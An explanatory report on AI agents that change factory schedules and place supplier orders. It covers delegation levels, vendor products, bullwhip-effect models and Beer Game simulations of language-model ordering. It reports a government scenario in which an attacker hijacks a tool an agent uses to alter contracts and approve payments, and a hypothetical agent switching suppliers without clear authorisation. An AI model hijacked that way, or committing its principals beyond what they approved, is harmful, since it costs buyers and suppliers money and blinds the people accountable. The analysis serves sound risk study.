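# AI agents in control of production schedules and supplier dealings: safety and accountability

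## What agents are given to do in factories and purchasing

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, databases and ordering systems. Vendors of business software now build such agents into the programs manufacturers use to plan production and buy materials. Some agents only read records and recommend a step to a person. Others have write access, which lets them change live records or send binding messages. They can move a job in a factory's schedule or order parts from a supplier without anyone approving that step. This raises the questions of what such agents get wrong, how far their errors spread through factories and contracts, and who is accountable for them.

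### From a customer's order to the shop floor

At a hypothetical maker of industrial pumps, sales staff forecast how many pumps customers will want in the coming months. Planners turn the forecast into a production schedule, which sets the machine, time, materials and workers for each job. In week 3, a customer orders 200 pumps for delivery in week 10, and a planner schedules their assembly for week 9.

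Planning software then works out the materials, a calculation known as material requirements planning. It starts from the bill of materials, the list of parts that go into one pump. Each pump takes two shaft seals, so the order takes 400. The factory has 150 seals on the shelf, but 50 of them are safety stock, inventory that the company holds to absorb errors in forecasts and deliveries. Another 100 are due soon from an earlier order. The sum is short:

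400 needed − (150 in stock − 50 safety stock) − 100 due = 200 to buy

The seal supplier's lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, is four weeks. Assembly begins at the start of week 9, so the seals must be ordered by the start of week 5. The software does the same calculation for motors, castings and bolts.

The buyer orders the seals with a purchase order, a formal order that usually becomes binding once the supplier accepts it. When the parts arrive, the warehouse books them in. A planner releases the production order, the internal instruction to build a given quantity by a given date, and the shop floor starts work.

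Workers and suppliers need notice of changes, so many factories freeze the next few days or weeks of the schedule. Within this frozen window, the company forbids changes or requires special approval for them. If the pump factory has a two-week window, the plan for weeks 8 and 9 is frozen at the start of week 8. By then, supervisors have assigned the shifts and the warehouse has begun to set out parts.

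Different software holds the records at each stage.

| Software | What it records | In the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software, usually an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system | Forecasts, customer orders, stock, bills of materials, purchase orders, production schedule | 200 seals on order, due at the start of week 9 |
| Execution software, usually a manufacturing execution system | Which production order is running on which line, with which batch of parts and what test results | 57 pumps finished on line 2, one rejected |
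| Machine control: programmable controllers and the supervisory systems above them | Speeds, pressures, temperatures, the state of each motor and valve | The force with which a press seats the seal |

### How an agent differs from planning software

The seal calculation follows a fixed rule. Given the same stock, orders and lead times, the software returns 200 every time, and a planner who doubts the figure can redo it on paper. Such software can also act without a person. Once someone sets a threshold, a reorder rule can send out a purchase order whenever stock falls below it. Agents therefore differ from earlier software in how they arrive at an action, rather than in their ability to act alone.

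To set up an agent, a company connects a language model to its mailbox and planning software and gives it a goal, such as keeping a pump order on time. The model's first output might be a search for open purchase orders. A program connected to the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or it reaches a set limit. Nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand. The agent may well use the company's old planning software as a tool in one of them.

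Definitions of "AI agent" vary in breadth. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes any compound software system that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in an environment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes agents more narrowly as systems that can take on an underspecified objective, act autonomously and make long-term plans. "Keep the pump order on time" is an underspecified objective because it leaves open whether to pay more, deliver less or disrupt another customer's job.

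A reorder rule cannot use a supplier's email saying that half the seals will ship on Tuesday and the rest once the oven works again, but a language model can turn it into dates and quantities. However, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA (the American civilian cyber agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate, explains that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. A planner cannot redo an agent's decision on paper, and the Australian Signals Directorate says that identical-looking prompts may lead an agent to take different actions, which makes its decisions harder to reproduce and audit.

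### Three degrees of delegation

Suppose that at the start of week 8 the supplier writes that the 200 seals will come two weeks late, at the start of week 11. The week 9 pump run is now short of parts and already inside the frozen window. The factory has 250 seals, including safety stock, which is enough to build 125 of the 200 pumps.

An agent that *recommends* reads the email, finds the purchase order, traces it to the pump run and then to the customer, and lists the factory's options. The factory could build 125 pumps now and the rest in week 11, buy seals from a more expensive supplier that delivers within days, or postpone the whole run and bring another job forward. A planner chooses and enters the change. The agent needs no write access, and if it has misread the date, the error does no damage until a person acts on it.

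An agent that *acts after approval* goes further and prepares the changes: new dates in the schedule, a purchase order to the more expensive supplier, a message to the customer. Each change waits at an approval gate, where a named person accepts or rejects it. The planner now checks the agent's answer instead of working it out.

An agent that *acts alone* makes the changes immediately. The planner learns of them afterwards, from a log or from a supervisor who reports that line 2 has the wrong parts. The company may still have limited the agent's authority, for instance by requiring a signature if the order to the more expensive supplier exceeds a set value.

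A single product can span more than one of these degrees. Microsoft offers an agent for purchasing departments in preview, before its general release. According to Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)*, the agent finds supplier emails that ask for a change to an order, identifies the changed fields, and checks how the change affects inventory, production schedules and customer deliveries. It labels each change "Has impact" or "No impact", and the purchaser then decides. The agent also follows up on late orders. According to Microsoft's *Follow up on purchase orders by using the Procurement Agent (production-ready preview)*, it drafts an email that the purchaser edits and sends, but an administrator can turn on automatic sending, which is off by default. When this is on, emails go out from the agent's own address and must carry a footer.

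Microsoft writes in the product's FAQ that nobody should ever use the generated content "without manual review or supervision", but in the same document it allows automatic sending after a long period of testing and reviewing drafts. These statements are consistent only if "supervision" can mean less than reading each message. Microsoft mentions only demonstration data when describing its own testing before release.

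Other vendors describe agents that complete the step themselves:

- SAP, the German business-software company, has an agent that checks material, capacity and schedule and releases the production order when the conditions hold, as reported in Food Logistics' *SAP’s New Joule Agents Automate Key Supply Chain Management Tasks*.
- In February Oracle (2026) announced one agent that helps run competitive bidding for cheap, frequent purchases, inviting suppliers under company policy, and another that identifies the part needed for a repair and orders it automatically.
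- Riff's *Production Exception Agent* requires live read and write access to the planning system, so that it can resequence production orders without a planner.

These sales descriptions are good evidence of the permissions that vendors now ask for, but they do not show how well the agents use those permissions. Deloitte, the consultancy, proposes going further, with agents that would resequence production and contact suppliers under preapproved rules and pass only novel or high-risk cases to people.

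Vendors tend to pair such descriptions with an assurance that people stay in charge. SAP (2026), presenting more than 60 supply chain agents for release in phases through the year, writes of work that proceeds "without manual intervention at every step" while people remain "firmly in control". Control here must mean setting the goals and limits rather than seeing each action before it happens, so a misread date in the pump order could go unnoticed.

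Scales of this sort are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only watch. More usefully for a factory, they also treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A company can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Buying a better model is therefore not in itself a reason to remove the approval gate.

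Dannhauer (2026), in *AI Agents in Practice*, recommends setting autonomy for each decision rather than for the agent as a whole. Routine tasks such as master data maintenance can run automatically, production planning and transport scheduling should wait for approval, and people should make strategic, safety-critical and liability-related decisions. Dannhauer works for INFORM, which sells planning software on the principle that humans retain control, so this advice serves the company's commercial interests. Setting autonomy by decision is still the right approach. In the pump factory, the same agent may send the supplier a reminder and make the change to week 9 within the same minute, and there is no reason to give it equal freedom in both.

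### What makes a process critical

How much freedom a decision can bear depends on what follows if it is wrong. In production and purchasing, four features raise the stakes.

Many of the agent's actions bind outsiders. When it orders seals from the more expensive supplier and the supplier accepts, another company starts spending money to fill the order. Lu Zhang (2026), in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, writes that intent becomes "economic commitment" when an agent moves from suggesting a purchase to placing one. In her invented example, which does not depend on a software malfunction, a primary supplier of electronic components runs short, and the purchasing platform moves volume to a second supplier within its programmed tolerances. The parts arrive on time but under different warranty terms. Weeks later defects increase, and the buyer has to find out whether anyone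 authorised the substitution.

Some of the actions are also impossible to undo. A planner can restore the old date in the schedule within seconds, but cannot reverse the effects if the supplier has already cut the steel, a crew has worked overtime or a truck has left half empty. An error may be cheap to correct for only a few hours, and those hours can pass overnight while an agent acts alone.

Each step also depends on the others. Microsoft says it built the impact analysis because one change from a supplier can affect safety stock, production schedules, transfers between sites and promises to customers. If the pump run moves to week 11, whatever was scheduled for that week has to move too, along with the purchase orders for that job. Swings in orders can grow as they pass up the chain to suppliers, which is called the bullwhip effect.

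A schedule has physical consequences because it determines which crew works nights, when a machine stops for maintenance, and how long a line has for cleaning between two products. An agent that brings a job forward to meet a delivery date may cut into maintenance time, put a tired crew on an unfamiliar machine, or leave a coating too little time to cure. These risks are inferred from what a schedule controls, not from a record of accidents caused by agents.

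A reminder about a late order has almost none of these features, while resequencing week 9 has at least three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would permit the reminder but rule out much of what vendors now advertise.

The agencies describe a scenario in which an organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and messages to vendors, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid friction. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the identity of a trusted agent. In a second scenario, several agents share a task such as approving payments, and the result is wrong even though no attacker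 is involved. Each agent made only a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to establish which component or design choice caused the error and who is responsible.

### Changing a schedule and commanding a machine

An agent that moves the pump run to week 11 only changes a record. Before a machine starts, a supervisor reads the schedule and an operator sets up the line. A controller also blocks certain commands, regardless of what is scheduled.

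The guidance from CISA and its partners for operators of critical infrastructure uses the Purdue model, a standard way of ranking industrial systems from field devices at level 0 through controllers, supervisory systems and execution software to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies observe that language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, where companies keep their planning software. At lower levels, AI is usually a predictive model with a narrow task, such as spotting an anomaly in a sensor reading. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate say that language models at these lower levels "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

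The agents in this field mostly work in planning rather than direct machine control, which provides real but incomplete protection. An interlock stops a press from closing while a guard is open, but it does not stop anyone from scheduling the press for three weeks beyond its inspection date. Planning and control can also be less separate in a highly automated plant, where releasing a production order may load machine settings with little human handling in between. An agent with permission to release orders may therefore affect the machines more directly than its place in the planning software suggests.

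## How one wrong decision spreads through a production plan

When an agent misreads an email and enters a false order, it changes one line in a database. Most of the damage comes later, when software, planners and suppliers act on that line. Researchers worked out how such errors spread long before language models existed, and their results apply equally to mistakes by clerks, reorder rules and agents.

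### Why orders swing more than sales

Procter & Gamble found that its distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' printer orders varied more than customer demand, and orders to the company's chip division varied even more. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) uses these cases to introduce the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the variation grows as orders pass from each company to its supplier.

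Their explanation starts from a shop where the effect is absent. Every week the shop tops up its stock to the same level, so it orders exactly what it sold the week before. This is the best policy if past sales say nothing about future sales, the supplier never runs short, placing an order costs nothing and prices stay constant. Dropping these conditions one at a time gives the four causes of the bullwhip effect:

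- When the shop forecasts from past sales, a good week raises its forecast. It orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra for the higher sales it now expects.
- When the shop fears a shortage, it asks for more than it needs, because many suppliers share out scarce goods in proportion to orders.
- When each order has a fixed cost, the shop orders rarely and in bulk.
- When prices change, the shop stocks up while they are low and then buys little for weeks.

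Bulk orders do the most harm if buyers place them at the same time. If ten customers each sell 10 units a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 3, and restock every five days, their supplier receives orders for 100 units a day on average. Under the formulas of Lee and colleagues, the standard deviation of those daily orders is about 9 if two customers order each day, 64 if they choose their days at random and 200 if all ten order on the same day. Simultaneous ordering was common because many assembly plants ran their planning software on the same monthly cycle. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. Purchasing agents that run on the same timer, or respond to the same news, could plausibly bunch their orders too.

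In these models, every buyer acts sensibly on what it knows. Sterman had earlier had people play the links of a supply chain in a classroom game, and he attributed the effect to players overlooking goods they had already ordered. Lee and colleagues agree that this happens, but they show that the effect can arise without that mistake. If a company replaces its buyers with agents built on a better model, the agents may track outstanding orders more reliably than people do. But if the orders they receive are still their only information about demand, they have the same reasons to order too much.

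### What forecasting alone adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much variation comes from forecasting and lead times. Their buyer forecasts demand by averaging it over the last p periods. Each period, the buyer orders enough to bring stock, including goods on the way, up to L times the forecast, where L is the lead time in periods.

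Suppose that demand rises by one unit in one week. The average rises by 1/p, so the stock target rises by L/p. The buyer must also replace the unit it sold, which makes the next order 1 + L/p units larger. After p weeks the high figure drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the buyer orders L/p units less than usual. If demand in one week is unrelated to demand in the next, the variance of orders (the square of their standard deviation) is therefore at least this multiple of the variance of demand:

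(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of two weeks and a five-week average, the result is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12. This figure is a minimum because a buyer that also keeps recalculating safety stock from recent forecast errors will vary its orders more.

The supplier then forecasts from these orders and amplifies them again. In a related book chapter, Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, compare this with a chain in which every company bases its forecast on sales to the final customer. With L = 2 and p = 5 at every tier, their formulas give the following multiples of the variance of customer demand:

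| Tier placing the order | Each tier sees only incoming orders | All tiers see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 9.32 |

Without shared data, the variance multiples compound from tier to tier, whereas with shared data only the lead times add up, to eight weeks by the fourth tier. Sharing the data cuts the final variance by more than half, but orders still vary more at each tier because long lead times magnify every change in the forecast.

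The model covers a single product with a fixed lead time and assumes that buyers can return surplus goods for free. It leaves out bulk orders, price changes and shortages. The formula also assumes that demand varies randomly around a constant average. The buyer would then do better to ignore the latest demand figure, so the 2.12 measures overreaction to chance. In the model of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, forecasting amplifies orders when a high week makes another high week more likely, so some reaction is justified.

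Chen and Samroengraja, in *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, model a factory that supplies several shops and find that reducing the variance of the factory's orders does not necessarily reduce total costs. The formula also assumes that a buyer with the same figures always places the same order. Language-model agents may order differently from the same figures, which causes the "agent bullwhip" that Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, measure in simulations.

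### An order recorded twice

Suppose a customer of the pump factory emails an order for 50 pumps and sends it again the next day with a corrected delivery address. An agent enters the two emails as separate orders. Each pump needs one motor, and the factory restocks motors under the rule above, with a two-week lead time and a five-week average.

The factory now has false demand for 50 motors, so it orders 70 more than usual (50 × 1.4). The motor maker uses the same rule and orders 98 extra rotors. The rotor maker orders 137 extra shafts. If all three companies had kept their stock targets fixed, each would have ordered 50 too many. The rest of the surplus comes from forecasting growing demand from one duplicate.

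Five weeks later the duplicate drops out of the averages, and orders fall below normal by 20 motors, 56 rotors and 118 shafts. If the rotor maker normally buys 100 shafts a week, its order under the rule is minus 18. In the model, it can return those 18 shafts for free. A real rotor maker would order nothing and keep the surplus, and the shaft supplier, which may have hired people for the rush, would have no orders from it that week.

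The surplus grows like this only while every company treats the record as real. A salesperson at the motor maker who knows the pump factory might phone to ask about the 70 extra motors, and the chain of orders would end there. The surplus could also get worse if the false orders use up the motor maker's stock, because its other customers may hear of a shortage and inflate their own orders. Lee and colleagues note that buyers do this even when the shortage is imaginary, and recommend that manufacturers share information about production and stock to discourage it.

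### What the false order does inside the factory

The duplicate also enters the production schedule, and the planning software calculates the materials it needs, as it did for the earlier pump order. *Material Requirements Planning* (Gershwin, 2006), lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a further step in which the software rounds each shortfall up to a permitted lot size. Fifty duplicate pumps, for example, need 100 shaft seals. If the factory has none to spare and the supplier sells them in boxes of 75, the software orders 150.

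Standard planning software does not check whether the factory has time to do the work. It uses a fixed lead time however busy a department is, so it can produce plans that nobody can carry out (*Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization*, 2024). Suppose the pump line can build 200 pumps in week 12 and has real orders for 180. The duplicate order for 50 raises the schedule to 230 pumps, which is 30 more than the line can build.

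The planner or scheduling agent has to deal with the extra 30. The crew can work overtime, or some pumps can wait until week 13, where they displace another job. Nothing in the records marks the duplicate as false, so the pumps that wait may well be a real customer's. That customer then receives them late, or the factory pays for express freight. Meanwhile, 50 pumps that nobody ordered take up motors, seals, shifts and warehouse space.

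According to Lee and colleagues, manufacturers that plan from distorted orders incur extra costs from unplanned material purchases, overtime, poorly used capacity, storage and premium shipping. They cite trade estimates that put the excess at 12.5% to 25% of costs. These figures come from a consultancy's 1993 report and cover the whole bullwhip effect, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of a single error.

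The cost of the duplicate depends mainly on when someone finds it. Until the factory orders parts, deleting the record is enough, but once it has built the pumps, it can only try to sell them.

### Schedule nervousness

A small correction can disturb a plan as much as a large error. Planners use the term "schedule nervousness" for drastic schedule changes caused by small deviations. Gershwin attributes it to software that calculates one exact plan for a factory where quantities and dates keep varying. Each time they change, the software calculates a new plan, which may be very different from the last.

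Lot sizes are often the reason. *Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System* (Greenwood, 2001), an MIT thesis on the aerospace supplier Hamilton Sundstrand, illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical part. The factory needs 100 pieces in week 5, 225 in week 8 and 195 in week 10. The software combines seven weeks of needs into one order, so the supplier's schedule shows 520 pieces in week 5. Then the factory scraps some parts and needs 5 more immediately. The seven-week window now starts in week 1, so the supplier's schedule changes to 105 pieces due at once and 420 in week 8.

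The supplier ships the 75 pieces it has and interrupts other work to make the remaining 30. When the 75 arrive, they cover the urgent need for 5 and most of the 100 needed in week 5. The software recalculates and now shows nothing due until week 5, when 450 are due. The supplier has disrupted its shop for 30 pieces that nobody needed yet, and has to make another 420 three weeks sooner than previously scheduled.

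Greenwood also measured how often the company's schedules changed, using 2,020 randomly chosen parts over 15 weekly schedules. The internal schedule listed what the factory needed each week, while the supplier schedule combined those needs into lots.

| | Internal schedule | Supplier schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with at least one change | 86% | 82% |
| Changes per part per week | 0.76 | 0.46 |
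| Average size of a change, in weeks of demand | 6 | 21 |

Lot sizes kept many small changes from reaching suppliers but made the remaining ones much larger. These averaged 21 weeks, or seven without the most volatile tenth of parts. Even a seven-week change could use up the stock of suppliers that held one to two months' worth, as their contracts generally required.

The company first tried to fix the problem by letting fewer employees alter production orders, retraining them and tracking their changes for many weeks, but saw no noticeable improvement. Most manual changes turned out to be correct and small, and the software made many more changes itself in each weekend run. An agent that handled production orders perfectly would therefore have left most of the instability in place.

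### When scheduling and purchasing agents react to each other

Suppose one agent manages the pump factory's schedule and another manages its purchasing. The seal supplier announces a two-week delay, and the purchasing agent enters the new date. The scheduling agent moves the pump run from week 9 to week 11 and brings a compressor job forward to fill the gap. The compressors now need their castings two weeks sooner, so the purchasing agent asks the foundry to hurry. The foundry agrees but delays some valve bodies it was making for the same factory. The purchasing agent enters this new delay, and the scheduling agent has to move another job.

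Each change makes sense given the one before, and neither agent has made an error. Whether the loop dies out depends on how much new delay each delay causes. As a rough guide, if each day of delay causes another half day elsewhere, an initial delay of one day grows to two days in total. If each day causes another nine-tenths of a day, the total is ten days. If each day causes another full day or more, the total keeps growing without limit.

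A similar loop occurred at Hamilton Sundstrand with people using ordinary software. Suppliers told the company they rearranged production to meet its sudden requests, which delayed other orders and left more parts overdue. Missing parts led the factory to postpone some jobs and build others instead, which changed the suppliers' schedules again. Greenwood also mentions a fault in the planning software that could create circular demand, in which moving a part from plant A to plant B generated a request to send it back. This fault does not seem to have caused much of the instability, but it shows that two sets of instructions can look correct and still keep reversing each other.

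The purchasing agent may strengthen the loop by learning from it. If deliveries keep arriving late, a sensible buyer raises its estimate of the lead time and orders more. *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect* (Michna and Nielsen, 2013) identifies such estimates as a separate cause of the effect. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017) gives a formula that equals the one above when the lead time is constant.

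In one example, a supplier takes either one or three weeks to deliver, with equal probability, and weekly demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. If the buyer forecasts by averaging the last five weeks of demand and five past lead times, the variance of its orders rises from 2.12 to about 4.1 times the variance of demand. Nearly all of the increase comes from the changing lead-time estimates, although the supplier's average is still two weeks.

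In this formula, lead times vary independently of the buyer's orders, whereas in the loop they depend on those orders. This dependence can also help the company. Michna and colleagues cite models that treat the supplier as a queue, in which steadier orders shorten the wait. An agent that didn't adjust its orders for small changes could therefore get its parts sooner.

### When faster reaction helps

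Speed lowers the risk when it shortens the lead time. If an agent's quicker paperwork and a faster supplier cut L from two weeks to one, the multiple falls from 2.12 to 1.48 at one tier, and from about 20 to about 5 over four tiers that see only incoming orders. A shorter lead time also lets the factory commit to an order later, which leaves more time to notice a duplicate.

Speed raises the risk when the agent bases large decisions on very recent data. If it checks stock every day and parts take ten working days to arrive, the multiple is still 2.12 when it averages demand over the last 25 days, but rises to 13 when it averages only the last five. Daily checks do no harm if the agent uses enough history for the lead time.

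Slow planning also gave people time to correct errors. Hamilton Sundstrand's calculation took about eight hours, so the company ran it once a week, on Sunday, and sent suppliers the result on Monday. If a clerk entered a duplicate on Tuesday and deleted it on Thursday, suppliers would never have seen it. An agent that replans after every email removes this pause. *World Class Master Scheduling* argues that infrequent runs never made factories stable, because demand kept changing and the shop floor wasn't told. That is true of real changes, and suppliers benefit from hearing about them early. Because a delay holds back real changes as well as errors, it is most useful for unusual entries that someone still has to check.

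Buffers also give people time, but planning software can undo their effect. It treats safety stock as a minimum and orders more as soon as planned stock falls below it. If a worker had scrapped 20 seals before the earlier pump order, the software would have ordered 220 instead of 200, although the safety stock could have covered the loss. Larger buffers help but cost more. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* tested safety stock in simulations, and according to Greenwood, it made schedules more stable but required too much inventory to be worth the cost.

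Shared data has a similar weakness, because every company acts on the same false record and may do so on the same day rather than after its customer's next planning run. The error does grow less if all tiers forecast from the same customer sales, with the duplicated order reaching 70, 90 and 110 units instead of 70, 98 and 137. Sharing helps most when the data come from an independent source. A distributor's own sales figures, for instance, would show no jump in demand and could expose the duplicate.

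False records can also start on the shop floor, without any misread message. At Hamilton Sundstrand, a worker who needed two washers might take 50 from the storeroom. The software would deduct all 50 and order 48 more for later jobs, even though the 48 unused washers were in a drawer at the workbench. Once the worker had used them to finish those jobs, the software could cancel the order. An AI purchasing agent connected to the same stock records would find the same shortage, and acting on it faster would only place the unnecessary order sooner.

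Factories have long limited nervousness by making fewer schedule changes. Many freeze the near-term schedule, and according to the textbook chapter *MRP Management*, planners often weigh a minor change before passing it on to other departments. *Less Nervous MRP Systems* turns this judgment into a calculation that changes the schedule only if the savings exceed the cost of the change. A company could give its agents the same rule, but it would first have to estimate that cost. Greenwood suspects that the difficulty of doing so is one reason the method never became popular.

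## Simulations of agents placing orders in a supply chain

The bullwhip formulas describe buyers who follow a fixed rule. Researchers have put language-model agents into simulated supply chains, mostly versions of a management exercise called the Beer Game, to find out what the agents order when they aren't given a rule. Unlike a factory, a simulation can replay the same weeks dozens of times, so researchers can measure how much an agent's orders vary when everything else stays the same.

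### How the Beer Game works

In the game, a retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a distributor, and the distributor buys from a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases to order from its supplier or, at the factory, how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see the orders they receive, and the players cannot talk to each other.

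In the version that Long and colleagues gave to agents, an order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Each week, a company pays 0.50 for every case in stock and 1.00 for every case it owes its customer. The players share the goal of keeping the four companies' total cost low. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on, and there are no other disturbances.

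The delay makes this hard. A retailer that is 10 cases short might order 10 extra, then another 10 in each of the next two weeks because nothing has arrived. The deliveries eventually bring 30 extra cases for a shortage of 10. Sterman attributed the bullwhip effect in this game to this mistake of overlooking goods already on order.

### Average costs and worst runs

Long and colleagues gave each of the four companies its own agent, all running on the same model. Every simulated week, the agent received a prompt listing the company's stock, backlog, latest incoming order, last order placed and last delivery. The agent replied with an order quantity, and the simulation placed the order without any approval. The researchers ran the game 30 times with each model and compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech, which included more than 100 students in total.

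Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged 3,207. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142, a third less, and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged 728. When the researchers added a spending cap and gave Qwen's agents each week's customer demand, the average fell to 652, 80% below the students' average. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reported a largest reduction of 67%, by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

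Older models did badly. GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093, more than twice the students' cost, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 11,743. Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most and that companies should look for reasoning ability. Qwen's lead over GPT-5 mini suggests that a model's size or reputation is a poor predictor of how well it places orders. There is some doubt about which model won, because an appendix lists the winning results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model.

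Two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in their instructions more than a quarter of the time. In the earlier article, Long and colleagues describe the fault as replies in the wrong format. Software can reject such replies automatically, but a correctly formatted order for far too many cases looks like any other order.

The averages hide large differences between runs. The researchers measured these in longer games of 25 weeks, again with 30 runs per model:

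| Model, without aids | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The text of the paper gives the range of variation as 26% to 45%, but its table lists 52% for Llama, and the underlying figures confirm the higher number. A company experiences only one run, so one that chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost could have paid 2.2 times that amount with the same prompts and the same customers. Low variation does not by itself make a model a good choice. GPT-4o mini's costs varied by only 13% in the 20-week game because they were high in nearly every run.

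Costs also rose steeply towards the end. Five extra weeks nearly doubled GPT-5 mini's average cost and more than doubled Qwen's, although customer demand had not changed since week 5. Costs also rose steeply for the student teams that kept playing.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns orders that swing from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns the same week in repeated games. By week 15, customers have bought exactly the same amounts in all 30 runs, so a fixed rule would produce the same order 30 times. Agents produce different orders, and Long and colleagues calculate how these differences grow from one company to the next:

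Ψ = variance across runs of a company's order in a given week ÷ variance across runs of its customer's order in that week

If Ψ is above 1, the runs differ more at the supplier than at its customer. A similar ratio divides a company's variance in one week by its variance the week before, and a value above 1 means the runs are diverging.

In the runs with Qwen, differences between runs grew both up the supply chain and over time. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also differed more between runs as the weeks passed. A slightly different order in week 6 leaves different stock in week 9, which changes the prompt and therefore the next order. The agents did not become steadier with experience, even when they received feedback on their costs.

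In a real supply chain, demand varies too, so Long and colleagues split the total variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance of orders within a demand pattern

The first term is the demand part and the second is the decision part. Suppose an agent orders 6 or 10 cases with equal probability when demand is weak, and 14 or 18 with equal probability when it is strong. The average order is 8 when demand is weak and 16 when it is strong. If weak and strong demand are equally likely, the demand part of the variance is 16. Each order is 2 cases above or below the average for that level of demand, so the decision part is 4 and the total variance is 20. Better sales data or smoother forecasts can reduce the demand part, but they do not remove the decision part.

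To isolate the variation caused by the agents' decisions, the researchers held customer demand at 4 cases a week in every run. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew over time and further up the supply chain.

A simplified model shows how fast such errors can grow. Each company tops up its stock to a target based on a smoothed forecast, and the target contains a small random error. One case too many in this week's target adds a case to this week's order and takes one off the next. An error with variance σ² therefore contributes 2σ² to the variance of the company's orders. Each further company multiplies the variance it receives by at least

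Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

where λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast and θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers. For θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If the targets of all four companies have a random error with a standard deviation of one case, the standard deviation of orders is 1.4 cases at the retailer and at least 7.5 at the factory. Cautious forecasts slow this growth but do not stop it. When λ is close to zero, Γ is close to 1, and the errors of the four companies add up instead of multiplying.

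Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow this rule, and the model, like the earlier bullwhip formulas, allows negative orders. In the model, however, small inconsistencies in each agent are enough to produce large ones at the factory, without any agent making a gross mistake.

### Why majority votes did not help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the same model several times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 samples for each order and then with 100, which takes 10,000 model calls for a single 25-week game. The runs still differed widely and included extreme orders. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

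The researchers conclude that the main problem is the model's lack of a stable ordering policy, rather than random noise in its answers. The model overreacts to backlogs or ignores goods on order, and further samples repeat the same faulty reasoning. According to their theory, a vote would also have to remove nearly all of the error at each company, because the chain amplifies whatever is left.

This explains why voting did not improve the orders. It explains less well why the runs still differed, since an error that all samples share should lead to the same bad order every time. The samples may have been split between two answers. If about half were for 8 cases and half for 20, for example, the winner could change from run to run even with 100 votes. Whatever the cause, a company that has several copies of one model check each other's orders should not count this as an independent check.

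### Spending caps, shared data and rewritten instructions

Long and colleagues also tried three aids that leave the model itself unchanged. The table compares the same model's mean costs over 20 weeks with and without these aids.

| Model | Spending cap | Current customer demand | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −25% | −18% | +22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −41% | −25% | −15% |
| GPT-4o mini | −39% | −38% | −44% |
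| Qwen-3 4B | −3% | −7% | +70% |

The spending cap gives each agent a fixed budget that its orders cannot exceed. If an agent runs out of stock and tries to place a huge order, the cap limits it to a smaller one, so the supplier does not see an extreme jump in demand. Qwen gained little from the cap over 20 weeks because it seldom needed it. Over 25 weeks, when its orders had more time to drift, the cap cut its average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. Variation between runs fell from 26% to 12%.

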